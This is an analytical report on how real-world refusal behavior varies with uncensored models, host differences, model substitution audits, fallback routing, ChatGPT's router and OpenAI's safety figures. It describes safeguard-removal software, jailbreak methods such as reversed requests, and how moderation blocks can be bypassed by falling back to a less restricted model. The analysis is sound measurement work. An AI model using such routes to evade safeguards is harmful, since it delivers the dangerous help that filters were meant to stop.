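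The README figures are ambiguous because Ollama both distributes models and runs them, so a project that mentions Ollama may be using it to run a file from Hugging Face. At least 43 percent of the applications mention neither Ollama nor Hugging Face.

A comparison between two suppliers supports the claim better. One family of uncensored models, available in Ollama's library, powers 499 of the applications, while models from the producer with about 1,800 copies on Hugging Face power only 109. However, the first family's creator has published 1,566 repositories, so its models were not scarce either. The 109 applications also have 4,264 of the roughly 11,600 GitHub stars given to all 1,643 applications, more than any other group with a known supplier. Ease of installation may explain how many projects people start, but not which projects attract attention.

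An analyst could test the claim by recording when each uncensored model entered Ollama's library and counting new applications that name it before and after that date. Similar models that never entered the library would show how much growth to expect without a listing. Until someone does this, the claim is plausible but unproven.

### Malicious and lawful uses

10a Labs judged 25 percent of the applications explicitly malicious and the other 75 percent ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications, although 16 percent of them process documents. Two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications for Lin and colleagues and judged only 14, or 6 percent, malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, while 10a Labs also counted tools for hacking and fraud, so the 25 percent and 6 percent figures don't measure the same thing.

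Uploaders declare fiction and sexual content as purposes far more often than hacking. In the data from Lin and colleagues, uploaders advertised 3,446 models for adult role-play, 2,369 for adult storytelling and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Some models were advertised for several purposes. The paper calls all of these "malicious functionalities", along with medical advice (390 models). Much of this is lawful for adults in many countries, though Lin and colleagues also found services that people used for sexual content about children.

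People have other lawful reasons to want fewer refusals. A novelist may need help writing a convincing murderer, and a security tester may need working attack code to check an employer's own systems. Guézennec, who trains people to use AI, asks Claude and an uncensored model the same question to show a class what safety training does.

Hugging Face's staff had such a reason when they switched to GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at the company. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华卫, 2026) reports that the closed models' safeguards couldn't distinguish the defenders from an attacker. But GLM-5.2 is an ordinary open model, so someone who meets needless refusals may only need a different model or access to a vetted program.

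A developer of software that removes refusals told Stokel-Walker that the software merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, considers free distribution an obvious risk. Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but ready-made models also reach people who couldn't. Much of the disagreement depends on how many would-be attackers need a ready-made model, which none of the three studies measured.

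### From repositories to people

Lin and colleagues describe a commercial role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, according to information on the service's own chat server. It repackaged two uncensored models under new names, so users couldn't tell which models they were talking to. Two downloads could have been enough to serve every user. But subscribers could also choose closed models, so even the user count doesn't show how many people used the uncensored ones.

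OpenRouter's rankings are little help in measuring the use of uncensored models. On October 3, 2025, Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on the platform. That finding may be out of date for the wider market, since a routing service now sells access to several such models from multiple hosts.

People who run a model on their own computer normally leave no public record of what they ask. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* calls the evidence anecdotal. Several people on X said they had made pornography with uncensored models, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research explosives for an attack. These accounts are good reasons to take the models seriously, but they don't show how common either use is.

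Computers left open to the internet by their owners are a partial exception. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 public-facing model services. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found about 10,600 public computers running Ollama, about 1,500 of which answered a test question. Researchers could check what fraction of these computers list an uncensored model, but the result would describe only carelessly configured machines.

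Even a good estimate of how many people use uncensored models could understate how often missing safeguards matter, because people may choose these models for requests that other models refuse. If 1 percent of users ran an uncensored model and each sent 20 times as many harmful requests as any other user, they would send about 17 percent of all harmful requests (20 of every 119).

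## One model name served by many hosts

When several companies sell the same open-weight model on a routing platform, two customers who choose the same name may get different refusals, because a host can compress the model, add instructions to it or put a filter in front of it without changing the name. An uncensored model usually has its own name, so a reader can tell it apart from the original in a list.

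### What the hosts of one Qwen model do differently

Many companies sell access to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B through OpenRouter, where one host's offer of one model is called an endpoint. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and 16 for Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. It recorded what the hosts disclose and checked whether each endpoint applied the customer's temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each token is.

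| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 21 | 16 |
| 16-bit precision | 2 | 2 |
| 8-bit precision | 10 | 5 |
| 4-bit precision | 3 | 5 |
| Precision not stated | 6 | 4 |
| Host adds its own system prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Endpoint ignores the temperature setting | 1 | 5 |

Developers usually publish weights at 16-bit precision, but hosts stated that they use it for only two of the Qwen endpoints. OpenRouter lets customers restrict a request to certain precisions. The options range from 4-bit to 32-bit and include "unknown", according to the documentation for Pydantic, a programming library that connects to the platform.

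A system prompt added by the host could affect refusals more than precision does, given how much claude.ai's prompt changed the results for Claude Fable 5.1. The host's prompt might make a model more or less cautious.

Hosts can also differ in the chat template, the file that converts a conversation into marked-up text in the format a model was trained on. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that an outdated template made Moonshot's Kimi K2 worse at calling outside tools, although the weights were the same. The post recommends copies of the model with templates updated after a particular revision, so a host that downloaded the model earlier might still have the old one. Developers also train refusals with a particular template, so the wrong one might weaken them, but the post reports tests only of tool calls.

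Limits on conversation length are harder to notice. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten services that resell access to many models. They gave GPT-4o an identity and a user's preference early in a conversation and asked it to recall both near the end. Through OpenAI's own API, the model passed this check at turn 24 in all five runs. Through one reseller, it passed in only one of five, perhaps because the service silently dropped the start of the conversation or switched to a weaker model. An operator's safety instructions also come at the start, so a service that drops the start could remove them too.

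### Dated versions and moving aliases

A dated name, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, refers to one release. A moving alias is an undated name that an operator can point to a newer release at any time. Many programmers expect an undated name to refer to the latest version.

On OpenRouter in September 2026, the undated address for V4 Flash led to the older release, 0423. Customers who wanted 0731 had to include the date. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, a model catalog entry, says that 0731 is the official release and supersedes the preview. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that DeepSeek kept the architecture and fine-tuned the model again. Even harmless fine-tuning can change what a model refuses, so a refusal test of 0423 would be weak evidence about 0731.

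More than a month after 0731 came out, 0423 still processed 5.19 trillion tokens in a week, about 30 percent of the two releases' combined total. Its volume was about the same as the week before, so customers weren't leaving it quickly. Some may have kept it to avoid unexpected changes in their apps, while others may have assumed that the undated address led to the newer release.

If OpenRouter had moved the undated name to the new release instead of listing the two separately, one total would have combined traffic from before and after the change. A refusal rate measured in June would then have seemed to apply to users in September who were getting different weights.

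### How OpenRouter chooses a host

A customer who asks for a model by name doesn't normally choose the host. OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* explains that the platform first prefers hosts without significant outages in the past 30 seconds. It then picks one of the cheapest of these at random, weighting each by one divided by the square of its price. The remaining hosts serve as backups.

Suppose three stable hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens and refuse 60, 80 and 90 percent of harmful requests. Their prices give them weights of 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so they receive about 73.5, 18.4 and 8.2 percent of first attempts. A tester who sent the same number of harmful requests to each host would report an average refusal rate of 77 percent. Customers with OpenRouter's default settings would see a rate of 66 percent, because the cheapest host gets most of the traffic.

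Other settings also affect which hosts receive requests. If a request needs outside tools or a very long reply, OpenRouter uses only hosts that support that. Customers can also name hosts, exclude them, or sort them by price or speed, which turns off the random choice. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* notes that adding ":floor" to a model's name sorts hosts by price but doesn't create a separate model entry. Someone who uses ":floor" and someone who sorts by speed could consistently reach different hosts, even though a ranking by model would probably combine their traffic.

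This also affects research on refusals. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) measured refusals in several models and accessed DeepSeek-V3.1 through OpenRouter. Unless researchers restrict such a test to one host, their result may be an average over several, and a replication could use a different mix of hosts.

### Model Equality Testing

Customers can't inspect a host's weights, but they can compare its replies with those of the published model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a two-sample test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. An auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same source. The auditor can't just look for identical replies, because even exact copies of a model usually write different text when they choose tokens at random.

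The test lines up two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. It uses these counts to calculate a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = average match among trusted replies + average match among the host's replies − 2 × average match between the two sets

If all three averages are 30 percent, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. If the host's replies instead match each other at 40 percent of positions but match the trusted replies at only 28 percent, the distance is 0.30 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.14. To check whether chance could produce such a distance, the auditor draws many pairs of samples from the trusted model and records how often their distance is at least as large.

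In simulations with about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting changes such as compression or watermarking. It also detected a Llama model the researchers had fine-tuned on code, even though the prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages. If a host had trained away a model's refusals, an auditor might therefore detect a change without sending any harmful requests, but the test wouldn't show that the refusals had changed.

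Gao and colleagues applied the test to nine companies' endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 of 31 endpoints as different from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. The 11 included all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's, and four from three other companies.

A host could fail the test without having used another model. Perplexity's replies varied less than the trusted model's, which could happen if the company had reduced the randomness. Still, its Llama-3 8B was about as distant from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two companies disclosed changes that could affect replies. One of them, Together, said it quantized models, yet all its endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together. The researchers didn't share their results with any host before publication.

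The 11 failures are now mainly of historical interest because the hosts and their software have had more than two years to change. The test prompts covered encyclopedia text, code and general instructions, so the results don't show whether any of the 31 endpoints refused more or fewer harmful requests.

### Later audits

A host could also use a cheaper model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of random substitution, along with quantization and hosts that try to evade benchmarks. If a host swaps the model for one request in ten, the other nine replies still come from the advertised model, so a comparison of averages may not reveal the change.

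Mei and colleagues designed their 2026 test for that case. It runs each reply through the claimed model and calculates how improbable the text is under that model. A host that changes its settings tends to shift the scores of all its replies together, so the test first adjusts for one common temperature. It then counts the replies that still look very unusual and flags the endpoint if there are more than honest settings would normally produce. With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting the substitution of one reply in ten in 13 of the 16 settings tested. Adapted versions of two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, detected none of these substitutions when calibrated to allow for the same honest settings.

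The researchers tested 26 OpenRouter endpoints that applied the temperature setting, disclosed no added system prompt and either stated at least 8-bit precision or stated none. The test flagged each endpoint in at most 7 percent of simulated audits. Mei and colleagues assumed that these hosts were honest and counted every flag as a false alarm, but the low rate is also some evidence that the hosts weren't often swapping in very different models. The test could still miss a closely related model. In one setting, where the previous Qwen release supplied a quarter of the replies, the test detected the substitution only 7 percent of the time.

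The results are much worse for resellers of closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the replies come from. The definition excludes OpenRouter. The study tested eight models at each of three services and compared the answers with fingerprints of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83 percent) matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

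Not all 11 look like attempts to save money. Four matched a newer or larger model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Another, sold as deepseek-chat, matched an older release of DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for successive releases, so that reseller may have kept an old version. When the researchers ran the fingerprint method repeatedly on three honest endpoints, it wrongly flagged them in 3 percent of runs. With so few endpoints, this check may understate how often the method confuses closely related models.

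Lin, Wan and colleagues found similar variation among their ten resellers. Their classifier recognized 97 percent of replies from OpenAI's own GPT-5 endpoint as GPT-5, compared with 13 to 97 percent of replies from each reseller. A low figure suggests that the reseller substituted another model, though changed settings could also make replies harder to recognize. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests methods for estimating the fraction of requests a reseller sends to another model. Such an estimate would be more useful than a pass-or-fail result for working out how many requests are subject to each model's refusal behavior.

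Customers complained about how Kimi performed when other companies hosted it, so Moonshot publishes a tool that checks those hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* described performance as "inconsistent across API vendors". The tool sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

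Moonshot AI released a broader testing tool with Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings explained many of the poor results and that differences between Moonshot's API and other hosts were widespread. The tool's six checks cover settings, images, mathematics, tool calls and coding, but not refusals. Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it benefits when customers doubt other hosts, although the published tests let those hosts check the results themselves.

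### Honest differences and chance

A host can change a model's replies without deceiving anyone. In an earlier study, Mei and colleagues found that Alibaba's own endpoint applies a penalty that discourages the model from reusing tokens. When they left such penalties out of the settings their test accepts as honest, it flagged Alibaba's endpoint in 27 percent of audits on short replies. An auditor relying on that version could have wrongly concluded that Alibaba had replaced its own model.

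Hosts can also disclose lower precision, as the hosts of the three 4-bit Qwen endpoints did. All three endpoints passed the test on short and long replies. Some of the 4-bit Gemma endpoints failed more often on long replies, up to 53 percent of the time, but the one with the highest rate also added its own system prompt and ignored the temperature setting. The Qwen endpoint with a documented system prompt failed in 79 percent of audits on short replies and 99 percent on long ones. Customers could read about the prompt, so the failures aren't evidence of fraud.

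Quantization weakens refusals in some models and barely affects them in others. If a host discloses the precision it uses, testers know what to look for, but they can't tell from the precision alone how refusals are affected.

Chance can make hosts look different even when they run identical systems. Suppose 21 hosts each have a 90 percent chance of refusing any harmful request, and a tester sends 100 requests to each. The standard deviation of a host's measured rate would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. With 21 hosts, the highest and lowest rates would typically differ by about 11 points. The gap would be smaller if the model answered most prompts the same way every time, but a ranking based on one run could still mainly reflect luck.

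A host that cooperates can provide stronger evidence. *DiFR* (2025) proposes a check in which an auditor compares the tokens in a host's reply with those the claimed model would have chosen from the same random seed. This removes much of the chance variation that affects a comparison of two sets of replies.

### Has anyone compared refusals across hosts?

Most comparisons of hosts measure quality. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports large differences between hosts in mathematics scores for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. ndurner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, reports a result closer to safety. Scores on security evaluations of the smaller gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between hosts. That result comes from a personal blog, and a security evaluation may test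 things other than refusals.

Zhang and colleagues measured how three resellers' endpoints responded to harmful requests. They used 150 requests, disguised them with four jailbreak methods, and had a language model score how harmful each answer was. With one method, which reverses the characters in a request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google's API but 0.67 to 0.68 through the resellers. In another test, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 at one reseller and 0.02 at OpenAI. On a set of 100 requests, that difference amounts to about two fully harmful answers.

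Gemini's lower scores at the resellers may reflect a less capable model rather than one that refused more often. Useful answers score higher, and a model has to understand a reversed request before it can give harmful help. At the same three resellers, Gemini's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84 percent to about 37 percent. The fingerprint test had identified the right model at all three, so passing an identity check didn't guarantee the same answers.

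*RefusalBench* (2026) also provides evidence that refusals depend on more than the weights. It sent identical biology prompts to models from several companies and found that strict refusal rates differed by as much as 94.5 percentage points. The paper attributes the high rates mainly to the system around Anthropic's models rather than to their weights. But because it compared different models, it doesn't show how much refusals vary when hosts run the same model.

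None of these studies compares plain refusal rates for one open-weight model across its hosts, although such a study would be cheap. Mei and colleagues spent $29.92 on API charges to collect 143,955 replies. At the same average price, sending 400 prompts five times each to all 21 Qwen endpoints would cost about $9. The tester would have to select each host by name and turn off backup hosts, since OpenRouter might otherwise send some requests elsewhere. The prompts should also include harmless requests, as in a test of derivatives.

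### When another model answers a blocked request

Some hosts also ask for moderation, which screens a prompt before the model answers, so two hosts with identical weights can treat the same prompt differently. According to OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging*, the error message for a flagged prompt gives the reasons, up to 100 characters of the flagged text, and the name of the host that requested moderation. A content filter set up on OpenRouter itself can also block a request before it reaches any host.

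A programmer can give OpenRouter a list of models, and if the first returns an error, the platform tries the next. By default, any error can trigger this fallback, including downtime, rate limits, prompts that are too long and moderation flags. One example in OpenRouter's documentation lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and MythoMax, a much smaller community-made model popular for roleplay, second.

A refusal written by the model is an ordinary reply, so it shouldn't trigger a fallback to another model. A moderation block can trigger one, so a user may see the model's own refusals but never learn that a request was blocked, because another model has already answered it.

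In a hypothetical example, an app sends 1,000 harmful requests to model A and lists model B as its fallback. A's host blocks 600 of them, which go to B instead, and B refuses 120. A receives the other 400, refuses 300 and helps with 100.

| | Answered by A | Answered by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Refusals the user sees | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| Harmful answers | 100 | 480 | 580 |

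The fallback reduces the number of blocks or refusals users see from 900 to 420. All 420 are refusals, since the 600 blocks never reach users. OpenRouter charges for the model that finally answers, so its ranking probably also credits B with those 600 requests, although the programmer chose A first.

An analyst who knew how many requests each model had handled could still misestimate the number of refusals. A and its filter together refuse 90 percent of harmful requests, and B refuses 20 percent. Applying those rates to A's 400 requests and B's 600 gives 360 + 120 = 480 expected refusals, 60 more than users saw. The estimate is too high because the 90 percent rate includes requests the filter refused, while A refused only 75 percent of the 400 that got past the filter.

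The app's developer can detect the switches because OpenRouter's response includes the name of the model that answered. The name doesn't show why the switch happened, so a moderation block can look like an outage unless the developer also has a record of the error. OpenRouter could publish how often moderation triggers a fallback for each model, which would let analysts count refusals that no user sees.

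## ChatGPT's in-product router

ChatGPT users choose a model or a subscription plan, but OpenAI's software may send a message to a different model because the question is hard, the user has reached a limit, or the topic is sensitive. Users usually have no record of which model answered. By contrast, when OpenRouter passes a blocked request to a second model, the app's developer can look up which one answered. OpenAI can record which model wrote each reply and which account rules applied, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company publishes.

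### How many people use ChatGPT

OpenRouter's rankings leave out the ChatGPT app, which has 1 billion weekly users according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenRouter handled 8.16 billion text requests in the week to December 6, 2026, but a count of requests can't be compared directly with a count of users.

Messages are a closer match for requests. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include OpenAI staff, reports about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 per user. That is more than twice the number of requests OpenRouter handled in a week nearly a year and a half later. The gap in the number of messages people typed is probably larger, because one instruction to an agent can trigger dozens of requests.

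### The launch of the router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a group of models under one name. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a fast model answered most questions, and a reasoning model worked through harder ones at length before replying. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, whether the answer needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data about when users switched models, which replies they preferred, and whether answers were correct.

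None of those signals was specifically about safety. Users who reached their limit got a smaller version of each model, so the name GPT-5 covered at least four models.

The router failed almost immediately. Willison (2025) quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that it had broken for part of a day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Fortune (2025) reported that many critics blamed the router for GPT-5's poor reception, and that many users had assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

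In another post, which Willison (2025) quotes, Altman wrote that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from less than 1 percent to 7 percent on the free plan, and from 7 to 24 percent on the paid Plus plan. OpenAI has found that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently than its other models, so the router may have changed the safety behavior that millions of people encountered without their choosing a new setting.

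The figures have limits. About 93 percent of free users still didn't reach a reasoning model on a given day, and some of the 24 percent will have picked one themselves. Altman published the figures three days after the launch, when people were trying out the new system and OpenAI was still adjusting how the router selected models.

### Sensitive conversations and unannounced switches

In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would also use the router for safety. When the system detected signs of acute distress, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected (OpenAI, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025).

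OpenAI began testing the router in the last weekend of September. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the router switched models one message at a time, and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. The Decoder reported that users got no notice of a switch, and that some had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which they had never selected.

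Many of the complaints came from people who had deliberately chosen GPT-4o, an older model. They objected partly to having their choice overridden and partly to not being told. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, describes the new features as a response to incidents in which ChatGPT validated users' delusions, and notes that OpenAI faced a lawsuit over the death of a teenage boy. Such incidents are a good reason to override a user's choice, since someone whose delusions a model is encouraging probably won't look for a more careful model.

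It is a weaker reason for not telling the user. A notice in the middle of a crisis might feel like a rejection, but without one, users could easily blame or credit the wrong model. Asking doesn't fully solve the problem, because the router works message by message and the model that answers "which model are you?" may not be the one that wrote the previous reply.

Within a week, OpenAI changed which model received sensitive messages. According to the October 3 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, the company had retrained GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, which now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did. Sensitive messages from people using the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model would now go to GPT-5 Instant. By mid-October, any September test of the reasoning model was therefore a poor guide to how ChatGPT answered those messages.

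The effect of a safety router also depends on what share of sensitive messages it recognizes. Suppose the model a user picked answers 70 percent of them well and the safer model answers 90 percent well. If the router recognizes 80 percent of them, users get a good answer 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86 percent of the time. If it recognizes half, they get one 80 percent of the time. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the router's detection rate, so outsiders couldn't do this calculation even if they had tested both models thoroughly.

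### How routing stands in late 2026

OpenAI has since withdrawn much of the routing for hard questions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a December 11, 2025, release note announcing its end for free users and for subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan. In August, 7 percent of free users reached a reasoning model each day. That share may well have fallen after the change, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated the figure.

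Paying users kept the automatic setting for longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reports that a redesign in spring 2026 moved it to a secondary menu. Under GPT-5.5, OpenAI let paying users turn it on or off. In August 2026, OpenAI began using one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick and slow answers on the Plus and Pro plans, with a slider for how long it thinks.

Routing for safety is harder to trace. In October 2026, OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* stated that quick answers on Plus and Pro no longer switched to longer thinking for complex requests, but that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety". By the end of the month, OpenAI had deleted the sentence about safety along with those about complex requests, so it may only have been shortening the page. The late November version doesn't say whether ChatGPT still switches for safety.

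The same page also leaves it unclear which model most people get. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 7 say that Free and Go users would get GPT-6 Luna starting the next day, but in late November OpenAI's help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for both plans. The page may have been out of date, or the rollout may have been incomplete. Free users presumably make up most of ChatGPT's billion users, so an outsider who wanted to test the model that most people talk to couldn't be sure which one it was.

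ChatGPT still switches models for other reasons. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan are moved automatically to a GPT-5.6 model when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. The "Latest" option in the model menu is a moving alias like those on OpenRouter. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models, so a person could return to an old chat and get a reply from a model with different training.

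One model name can also refer to two versions inside ChatGPT. OpenAI tuned the August update of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and offered it only in ChatGPT's chat mode. Codex and Work, the modes for coding and longer tasks, kept the existing version. Researchers usually test OpenAI's models through its API, because software can send thousands of prompts that way, but the chat version wasn't available there. Researchers who measured GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals through the API would therefore not have tested the version that subscribers used in chat mode.

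### Requests flagged for cybersecurity risk

OpenAI has also switched models for cybersecurity requests, at least in its coding products. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, though this source is an automated news summary and so fairly weak.

OpenAI documented a different procedure for GPT-5.6 in a help page from mid-2026. A request about cybersecurity or biology could trigger an extra automated check. If the check found the answer safe, the reply continued after a delay. Otherwise, the user saw a message that the content couldn't be shown. Some users could also choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but OpenAI promised that this control would not "silently switch models". On the same page, OpenAI described the checks in Codex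 and the API and said they would come to ChatGPT with GPT-5.6. According to later help pages, some of these requests in ChatGPT may need additional checks or be refused.

There is no good evidence that ChatGPT currently reroutes cybersecurity requests without telling users, although the promise covers only the retry button. Luna did not use the extra check, presumably because a weaker model can do less harm. Luna became the default for free users that August, so most ChatGPT users may never have encountered this safeguard, even if they asked for the same exploit code as a paying subscriber. Luna's own refusals and OpenAI's other safeguards would still have applied.

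After an account sent many risky requests, OpenAI could also temporarily run the check on everything that account sent to the larger GPT-5.6 models, including questions unrelated to security. OpenAI planned to share this status between Codex and ChatGPT, so a security engineer's work in Codex could slow down a recipe question in ChatGPT later that day.

OpenAI's Daybreak program loosens cybersecurity safeguards for approved users. Users need the higher of its two approval levels before GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol will refuse less, and in Codex they also have to turn on a switch. OpenAI says the safeguards in its API differ from those in Codex.

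### Safeguards that depend on age

OpenAI gives teenagers stricter safeguards than adults. In September 2025, it introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. In December, it added separate principles for teenagers to the Model Spec. Under these principles, the model should, for example, refuse to take part in violent or sexualized roleplay and encourage teenagers to involve a trusted adult when there is a real risk.

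By August 2026 OpenAI was applying such rules to "users we believe are under 18", so it had to estimate who was a teenager. For these users, it had trained GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid romantic roleplay and added limits on topics such as eating disorders and dangerous activities.

Any estimate of age will be wrong for some people. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers, and the system recognizes 90 percent of them but mistakes 5 percent of the adults for teenagers. It would apply the teen rules to 90 teenagers and 45 adults. Ten teenagers would get the adult rules, and one in three people under the teen rules would be an adult. The true numbers may be much better or worse, but an outsider would need both error rates to work out how many teenagers the safeguards reach.

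Outside tests suggest that these protections fail in some important cases. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, tested ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 and called it an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the alerts to parents did not work as intended. It also covers OpenAI's first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT.

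Testers can show that an alert failed to arrive for a test account, but they can't see how many real conversations should have triggered one. Some safeguards also depend on how many messages staff can read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

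OpenAI published its most useful figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). It estimated how many people showed signs of three kinds of trouble and how much a new version of GPT-5 had improved the replies.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
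| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Desired replies on a hard test, old GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Desired replies on a hard test, new GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The 0.15 percent for suicide covers users whose conversations included explicit signs of possible planning or intent. If the same share applied to the 1 billion weekly users of August 2026, that would be 1.5 million people a week. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

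These figures come much closer than any token share to measuring users' exposure to safety behaviors. They are based on people rather than tokens, and the results for real traffic cover the replies that ChatGPT's users received, with the router, system prompt and account rules in place.

### Definitions, grading and timing

Even so, OpenAI decided what counted as a sign of distress, what counted as a good reply, and when to publish.

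OpenAI acknowledges that small errors matter a great deal when measuring something rare. Suppose 0.10 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning. If the detector flags 80 percent of them and 0.07 percent of everyone else, it will flag 0.08 + 0.07 = 0.15 percent of all users, and nearly half of those flags will be mistakes. OpenAI didn't state how often its detector was wrong or whether it had corrected its estimates for these errors.

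The suicide-related shares of users and messages also use different definitions. The user share counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message share includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Dividing one by the other therefore wouldn't show how many such messages each person sent.

The hard tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. An old model will score badly on a test made from its own failures, and a different model could score higher without being better overall. In both categories, undesired replies fell further on the test than in real traffic. For psychosis and mania, they fell from 73 to 8 percent of replies on the test, an 89 percent drop, compared with a 65 percent drop in real traffic.

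The clinicians' ratings are a useful check on the company's automated grading. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found smaller improvements than the automated grading did, although they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the old GPT-5. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two people who each approved half the replies at random would agree about 50 percent of the time, so the clinicians agreed more often than chance but still often disagreed about what a good reply is.

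The largest gap is that OpenAI reported how far the rate of undesired replies fell in real traffic, but not the rate itself. The published figures are consistent with a 65 percent fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. Ten times as many people would have received a bad reply in a crisis in the first case as in the second.

OpenAI also released the estimates together with news of an improvement. That day it expanded the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, though it described the changes as making longstanding goals more explicit. It hadn't published matching figures in August, while people were using the version that later scored 27 percent. A company that reports on a fixed schedule can't choose a favorable moment. A year later, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a second set of estimates that would show whether these shares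 had risen or fallen.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that covers conversations about everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Outsiders can use it to check OpenAI's grading, an advance on the private tests of 2025. But if they run it through the API, they test a model without ChatGPT's router or age rules. The benchmark also doesn't measure how many users have such conversations.

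### Reports on what people do with chatbots

AI companies publish more about their users' tasks than about the safeguards those users encounter. Chatterji and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort a sample of ChatGPT messages by topic and found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 percent. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts Claude conversations by the kind of work they involve, but neither study reports how often the model refused.

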